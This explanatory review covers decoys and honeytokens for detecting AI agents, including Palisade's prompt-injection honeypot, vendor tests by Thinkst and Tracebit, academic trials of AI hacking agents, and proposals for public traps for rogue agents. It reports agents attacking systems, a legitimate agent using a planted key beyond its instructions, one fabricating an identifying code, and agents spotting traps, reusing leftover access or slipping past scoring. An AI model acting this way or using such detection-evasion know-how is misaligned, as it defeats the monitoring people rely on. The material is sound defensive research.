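How many false alarms a honeytoken outside the sandbox would raise depends on what its owner wants to detect. An agent that stays in its sandbox can't read the token, so there should be few false alarms if the owner wants to know about every boundary crossing. There would be a great many if the owner wants to detect only bad intent. In Siren, fewer than one in ten of the newer models' attempts to reach outside the sandbox led to misaligned use.

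That proportion doesn't apply to ordinary work either. Measuring a realistic false-positive rate would require many routine jobs, with honeytokens present and no gap the testers made on purpose.

An agent on a programmer's computer usually has all of the programmer's permissions, which is more access than any one task needs. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by a writer who has worked in network security since 2005, explains how a well-behaved agent can come across a decoy. It may read credential files while gathering background, or decide that a password it has found is relevant to the job. The essay nevertheless recommends treating any access to a planted credential as a sign of misbehaviour, since nobody directed the agent to it. That is reasonable for finding out where agents have too much access, but it works less well for finding a dangerous agent among many that are merely thorough.

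An alarm can be correct even when the agent is honest. The essay describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent could collect credentials for a thief this way without any bad intent. The alarm alone wouldn't show whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a corrupted model or simple overreach.

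A legitimate agent can use a decoy credential, even though using one should be much better evidence of hostile intent than reading one. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a case in a laboratory version of a company's records service, which several attacking agents shared with one legitimate agent. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched a false key that looked like an accidental leak, used it instead of its own and lost its access.

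In another trial with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the false key and did not use it. Two trials are far too few to estimate a rate, and both models were small enough to run on the researcher's own machine. A more capable agent would probably be less likely to discard a working key. But the traditional claim that decoys cause few false alarms is about people, who would hardly ever discard a working key.

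The students in Ben Salem's study had planted their own decoy files and could remember which ones to avoid. An agent starting a new job has no such memory, and its owner can't safely give it a list of the decoys, because a hostile or hijacked agent would then have the list too.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, one of which is hostile, and honest agents read a honeytoken in 0.5% of jobs. The system would stop about 50 honest jobs for every hostile one. Some companies might accept that, particularly if most of the 50 agents had accessed something they shouldn't have, but others would soon switch the system off.

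Ghifiardi concludes that use of the bait is strong but not conclusive evidence, and favours narrow, easily reversed responses. In the laboratory, an alarm cut off only the client that had caused it, for 15 minutes. In a separate test on Google's cloud service, the system refused the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds of the start of a decoy login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests, but it never touched a decoy, so the test did not show how the system would treat a legitimate client that did.

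### Palisade's search for AI hackers

The owner of an internet honeypot who wants to study AI attackers has trouble finding the agents among the ordinary hacking scripts that make up nearly all of the traffic. Honest visitors are less of a problem.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy remote-login servers that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up at ten internet addresses in various countries. The servers' replies contained instructions addressed to a language model, a defensive use of prompt injection. An ordinary script would ignore these instructions, but an AI agent might obey them. A person could also follow them, so the researchers measured how quickly each visitor responded. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed longer to read and type.

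In about three months, Palisade Research's honeypot servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of which looked as if they might come from AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 potential agents. Three of the 14, or about one in every 5.5 million attempts, had also passed the speed check.

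Even 14 may be too many. The dashboard lists only seven source addresses for the 14 attempts. Three of these account for ten of the attempts, and two of those three are almost identical, so they may well belong to the same person.

The share of attempts is a poor guide to the share of attackers, because a script can try thousands of times. A single address made 156,368 of the attempts, while an agent that broke in once and looked around would count as one attempt. *hunting for ai hackers llm agent honeypot*, a post about an earlier count, concluded that AI hacking agents existed but were at a very early stage of adoption. That conclusion was fair at the time if most agents obeyed the planted instructions.

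Newer agents may ignore the injected instructions because, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. Palisade's system can't distinguish an agent that ignores the instructions from an ordinary script. Its servers found eight potential agents in the first 8.1 million attempts and six in the next 8.5 million. These similar counts suggest that AI hacking wasn't growing, but the count would also have stayed level if the number of agents had quadrupled while the share that obeyed the instructions fell from 80% to 20%.

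Better evidence of growth comes from *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), which notes that criminals and spies were using ARTEX, a free AI hacking program, within weeks of its release in July 2026.

Pasquini and colleagues have built decoys that don't depend on an agent's obedience. To get what it wants from the decoy, the agent has to write something, such as a short record of a change it is making. The wording and the details included are often enough to identify the model. The system picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. The writing still helped identify the model when the researchers told agents to give a false name, which made the names themselves useless.

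A real attacker might use a model outside the 15, and the system would have no samples of it to compare. Identifying the model also doesn't reveal who is running it or why. The system should still count AI attackers more reliably than planted instructions do, because an agent has to do what the decoy requires to continue its own task.

### Two vendors' results

Two companies that sell decoys report much higher catch rates in their own tests. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) introduces a decoy service that greets any agent that contacts it, offers to help with its goals and asks it questions. In Thinkst's internal tests with a variety of models, agents tripped its decoys "100% of the time".

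Thinkst doesn't give the number of runs, and even a perfect record over 30 runs would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. The claim is plausible for an agent that explores a whole network, because such an agent will contact most of the servers it finds. In the Tularosa study, all the professional attackers who faced decoys also touched at least one. But an honest agent asked to list the company's servers would probably connect to most of them too, including the decoy, and a catch rate measured on attackers doesn't show how often that would happen.

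The agents' statements in these conversations are less reliable than the alarm. When the decoy asked one agent for a code identifying its machine, the agent made one up.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay*, published in October 2026, reports 773 runs in which seven models attacked a simulated company in Amazon's cloud, with about ten runs for each model and each type of decoy. Each agent began with limited access and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data. Tracebit compared ordinary decoys, which only raise an alarm, with nine that were more elaborate and were meant to waste an agent's time or change its mind.

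One of the nine was a false security report that described real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving targets they could have broken into.

| Models | Decoys | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | Ordinary only | 39 of 40 |
| The same four | Ordinary, plus the false report | 2 of 40 |
| The same four | Ordinary, plus all nine elaborate ones | 0 of 40 |
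| All seven | Ordinary only | 70 of 71 |
| All seven | Ordinary, plus all nine elaborate ones | 13 of 70 |

A fall from 39 runs to 2 is far too large to be chance. But the four models in that comparison are the only ones that never reached an objective against all nine decoys together, so Tracebit seems to have selected the models that were easiest to deceive. The other three, Astra, GLM and Opus, reached an objective in 13 of their 30 runs against the full set. Astra did so in 8 of 10, although it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit also reports that Astra reached its objectives sooner with the false report than without it. Perhaps Astra used the list of things to leave alone as a list of targets.

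Tracebit sensibly left out refusals and technical failures, because neither would be a success for the decoys. It admits to being "naturally biased" and says that more capable models have been harder to deceive. It also reports that, while it was building the test environment, agents recognised the imitation cloud, found access that earlier agents had left behind and completed attacks that the scoring software failed to detect. If the software also missed successful attacks in the October results, and did so more often when agents took unusual routes around decoys, the results would overstate how effective the decoys were.

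The false report does show that some agents will give up a real target if they believe it is a trap. Landsborough and colleagues hoped for this effect on human intruders when they proposed making real machines look like honeypots. The effect helps defenders, but it makes a log that records no attack harder to interpret, because an agent that left a target alone may have been willing to attack it but wrongly believed it was a trap.

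### What independent tests add

The independent evidence supports the vendors' claim that AI attackers often fall for decoys, but not that they always do. In two of Ghifiardi's sessions, an attacking agent found a real key that had leaked and used it to steal the records in six steps. It never touched a decoy because it had no need to explore further. These sessions used only one small model, but they show that a 100% catch rate can't be a general rule.

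Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 on each of three versions of the system. The agent stole the records in every session with the leak open and in none with it closed. When a false key replaced the closed leak, the agent again failed every time, and in 19 sessions it used the false key and lost its access. The decoy therefore worked well as an alarm, but closing the leak had already prevented every theft. Comparing only the first and third versions would have made the decoy appear to prevent the thefts. Tracebit's comparison avoids this problem because the simulated company had the same weaknesses in every version.

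Roh and colleagues, at Soongsil University in South Korea, built a system that redirected an agent attacking a website to an isolated copy of the site once the agent touched a decoy or sent certain suspicious requests. All its later requests went to the copy. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real sites without this defence and 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 without it and none with it, although only 31 of its runs with the defence were valid.

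The researchers had designed the defence around Opus 4.8 and those 40 sites, so a further experiment on 20 new sites is more convincing. ARTEX broke into 15 of the new sites without the defence and none with it. In about half of its runs against the defence, ARTEX's attack still worked, but on the copy instead of the real site. The decoys made the attacker easier to identify but did little to reduce its capability.

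ARTEX also reported a planted false secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, although it had been instructed to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In five of those reports it correctly labelled another item as a decoy, so it applied that scepticism inconsistently.

*Honeyquest for LLMs*, a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton at the security company Horizon3.ai, found the same inconsistency on a larger scale. The company summarises it in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The researchers showed 21 models descriptions of computer systems, some of which contained traps, and asked what they would attack. The models chose the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human professionals in an earlier study. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still chose to attack it 73% of the time. How often a model recognised traps was almost unrelated to how often it fell for them.

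Horizon3.ai also sells security products. Because this was a questionnaire, the models had nothing to lose by choosing a trap. They may also have marked more items overall, since they picked out 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the people. Anyone who marks more items will tend to choose more traps as well as more real weaknesses, even if they are no more gullible.

This result seems to conflict with Tracebit's. The questionnaire's models identified traps and attacked them anyway, while some of Tracebit's agents left real targets alone after reading that they were traps. The source of the suspicion may explain the difference. The questionnaire's models were only guessing that something was bait, and they faced no penalty for attacking it. Tracebit's agents had read a document that stated it as fact. A model may need more than a slight suspicion before it passes up a target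 it would otherwise attack.

Decoys could be much less effective against attackers who have learned in advance how to recognize them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases, and in 97% when its instructions included specific clues to look for.

### Public decoys for rogue agents

The decoys described so far protect a particular system or record whoever attacks it. A more ambitious proposal, from online discussions of AI safety, is to set up many public decoys to find rogue agents, meaning AI agents that operate outside anyone's control. These decoys would offer things that such an agent would badly want but that people and businesses would hardly need. One suggestion is to offer computing power for rent without identity checks.

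Some decoys would be obvious and others well hidden. If agents took only the obvious ones, the rogue agents at large would probably be unsophisticated. Activity in the hidden ones would be a more serious warning. A shared dashboard would count the alarms. Supporters want to start early, while rogue agents are few, to establish a baseline. A sharp rise in alarms just after a company released a publicly downloadable model would then be a reason to investigate that model.

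It may be hard to find bait that only a rogue agent would take. Criminals also like anonymous computing, and Britain's National Crime Agency had no trouble attracting human customers to its fake websites. An AI agent working for a criminal would also look much like one working for itself. The early baseline would help account for a steady background of human visitors, but it wouldn't distinguish a rise in rogue agents from a rise in criminals who use AI. A newly released model might well cause both. Palisade's project, which tried only to tell AI from other attackers, confirmed three cases of AI in more than 16 million attempts.

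Supporters also acknowledge that a superintelligent system would probably see through the decoys or have better ways of getting what it wanted. People might also be too slow to act on an alarm, or too dependent on AI by then to shut much of it down. Supporters answer that weaker rogue agents are likely to come first and are worth catching, which is also the usual reply to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

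Another objection is that developers may train later models on published descriptions of decoys, so a rogue agent could know about a trap before encountering it. Critics therefore suggest that people who build decoys should say publicly only that they have done so, and share the details privately. The concern is realistic. Tracebit expects models to learn from its research "before long" and believes it will have to keep changing its decoys as a result.

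Supporters of openness reply that people need working examples to learn from, and that publicity encourages more people to build decoys. They also argue that a rogue agent that knew something about decoys would have to waste effort checking whether each opportunity was real. Some suggest that the possibility of a trap alone could deter an agent that had no other reason to hold back, because if some decoys were better disguised than others, the agent could never be sure it had seen the best-disguised ones.

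The harm from publication depends on what the material reveals. The jump from 19% to 97% came from specific clues in the agent's instructions, and a description in a model's training data would presumably have a weaker effect. The jump also involved standard honeypot programs, which have known giveaways. A thief who knows how honeywords work still has to pick one password out of twenty if nothing distinguishes the real one. Anthropic could publish its method and software because each company chooses its own honeytokens. Secrecy matters most for decoys that someone can recognise from a description, which include most of the honeypots that researchers have found on the internet.

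The argument from deterrence has a different weakness. An agent that avoids an opportunity because it might be a trap does no harm there, but it also leaves no record. If publicity made every rogue agent cautious, the dashboard would show no more alerts than if there were no rogue agents. Supporters therefore can't count on the same decoys both to deter rogue agents and to measure how many there are.

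Keeping the designs secret would preserve more of the decoys' value as a measure, but outsiders could not test the decoys against known agents to estimate how many they miss. Everyone who relies on the results would have to trust the builder's estimate.
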